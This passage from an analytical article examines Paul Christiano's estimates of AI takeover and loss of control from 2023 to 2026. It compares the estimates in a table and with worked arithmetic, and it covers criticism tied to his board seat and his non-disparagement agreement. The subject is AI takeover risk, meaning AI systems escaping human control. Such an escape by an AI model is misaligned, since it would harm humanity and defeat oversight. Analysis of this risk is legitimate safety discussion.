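### How slowing down changes the numbers

Christiano's all-things-considered estimates depend heavily on how many people choose to go slowly. In his third lecture, he recommended transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down. His estimates already account for what he expects people to do about these.

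The September and November figures can be combined to show how much he was counting on. Suppose that the coin flip covers the same three years as the 15%, and that any slower path is completely safe. The chance that developers take the fastest path would then be

0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 30%

Slower paths surely carry some risk, so the true number must be lower. He must therefore have thought in September that developers were fairly unlikely to go as fast as possible with no thought for safety. If his all-things-considered estimate had risen by November, this limit would rise too.

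On the podcast, Christiano argued that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms, because their security was too weak to prevent theft and a thief could race ahead if the companies later slowed down. Constantin reports that he thought fixing their security would take at least some months, possibly 6 to 12. By his estimates, superintelligence might arrive before then. He admitted that few people shared his view, but he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

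If a pause began next month, 10% would probably be too high for the following year, even if it was a sensible estimate in November. So a low rate of disaster after a pause would not prove him wrong.

### 2023 and 2026 side by side

Most of Christiano's figures from the two years differ in the event, the period or the condition, and often in more than one of these:

| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
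|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | All things considered | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by systems that humans build | No deadline | All things considered | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by systems that humans build | No deadline | No effort to avoid it | 50% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
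| November 2026 | AI takeover | Not stated | Fastest and easiest path | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Some precautions | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowing down | "Maybe" one in three |

Christiano's 15% estimates from 2023 and 2026 measure different things. The 2023 figure was for a takeover at any time by the AI systems that people build, excluding any takeover by their successors. The 2026 figure was for any loss of control by September 2029. The later estimate is a much more urgent warning because it covers only three years.

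His earlier views on timing allow a rough comparison over similar periods. In October 2023, he gave Patel a 15% chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere by 2030. If a takeover needed AI about that powerful, and followed in 22% of cases, his views at the time would imply

15% × 22% ≈ 3%

for a takeover by 2030. The September 2026 estimate, for nearly the same date, is about five times as high. AI that could not build a Dyson sphere might still take over, and early arrival might be especially dangerous because nobody would be ready. Even doubling the old number to allow for this leaves it at less than half the new one.

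It is less clear whether he thinks takeover is more likely over the whole future. If his total were still 22%, only 7 percentage points would be left for the years after September 2029. In a world that had survived until then, the remaining risk would be

(0.22 − 0.15) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 8%

This would make sense if he expected the most dangerous period to be over by then. But he thinks AI could need several years just to automate its own research, so much of the danger would come later. His total has therefore probably risen, although he has not published a new one.

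The conditional figures near 50% are more alike. In 2023, Christiano imagined that nobody would try to avoid takeover, and in 2026 he imagined people building AI as quickly and easily as they could. Under either condition, a company might still fix faults that annoyed its customers. If the 2026 estimate has no deadline, he thinks careless development is about as dangerous as he did in 2023 but expects the danger much sooner. If Wells is right that the estimate covers only three years, Christiano also thinks careless development is more dangerous than he did before, because he now expects the same risk within a much shorter time.

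### Subjective numbers and a board seat

According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that the September percentages were personal judgements. Christiano had said so himself, and he was even more reluctant to give a number in his first lecture. This is a good reason not to treat the difference between 4% and 5% as meaningful, but it doesn't show that the real risk is small, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high.

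Gizmodo also noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though it thought it would be cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano runs such an organisation, and the incentive is real. But he already put the probability of AI takeover in the tens of percent in 2023, so the incentive would mainly have to explain why he now expects takeover sooner.

The new estimates concern loss of control, so Gary Marcus's doubt about near-term extinction does not directly address them. But Christiano wrote in September that most people could die if humans permanently lost control, so the two probably disagree about extinction as well.

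Other critics worried that the board seat had made Christiano more cautious in public. Readers inferred from his notes on communication that he had softened the tone of his September statement because he was now a director. One thought it useful to imagine how he would have written it if he were not a director. Another still found it stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that a director's caution may have softened it while the immediacy of the risk made it much harsher.

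Some of the criticism was about trust. One researcher resigned from a group in which Christiano is influential because they interpreted his new position as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. A reader asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement, which he had never mentioned publicly, and said that he no longer held any OpenAI shares. Another reader, who had also worried that this made him less likely to speak out, found his long explanation fairly reasonable.

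If his board seat softened his wording in September, he was more concerned than the statement suggests. He was still on the board in November when he publicly criticised OpenAI's security in much stronger language, stressing that he was speaking as a private citizen. He said on the podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms.
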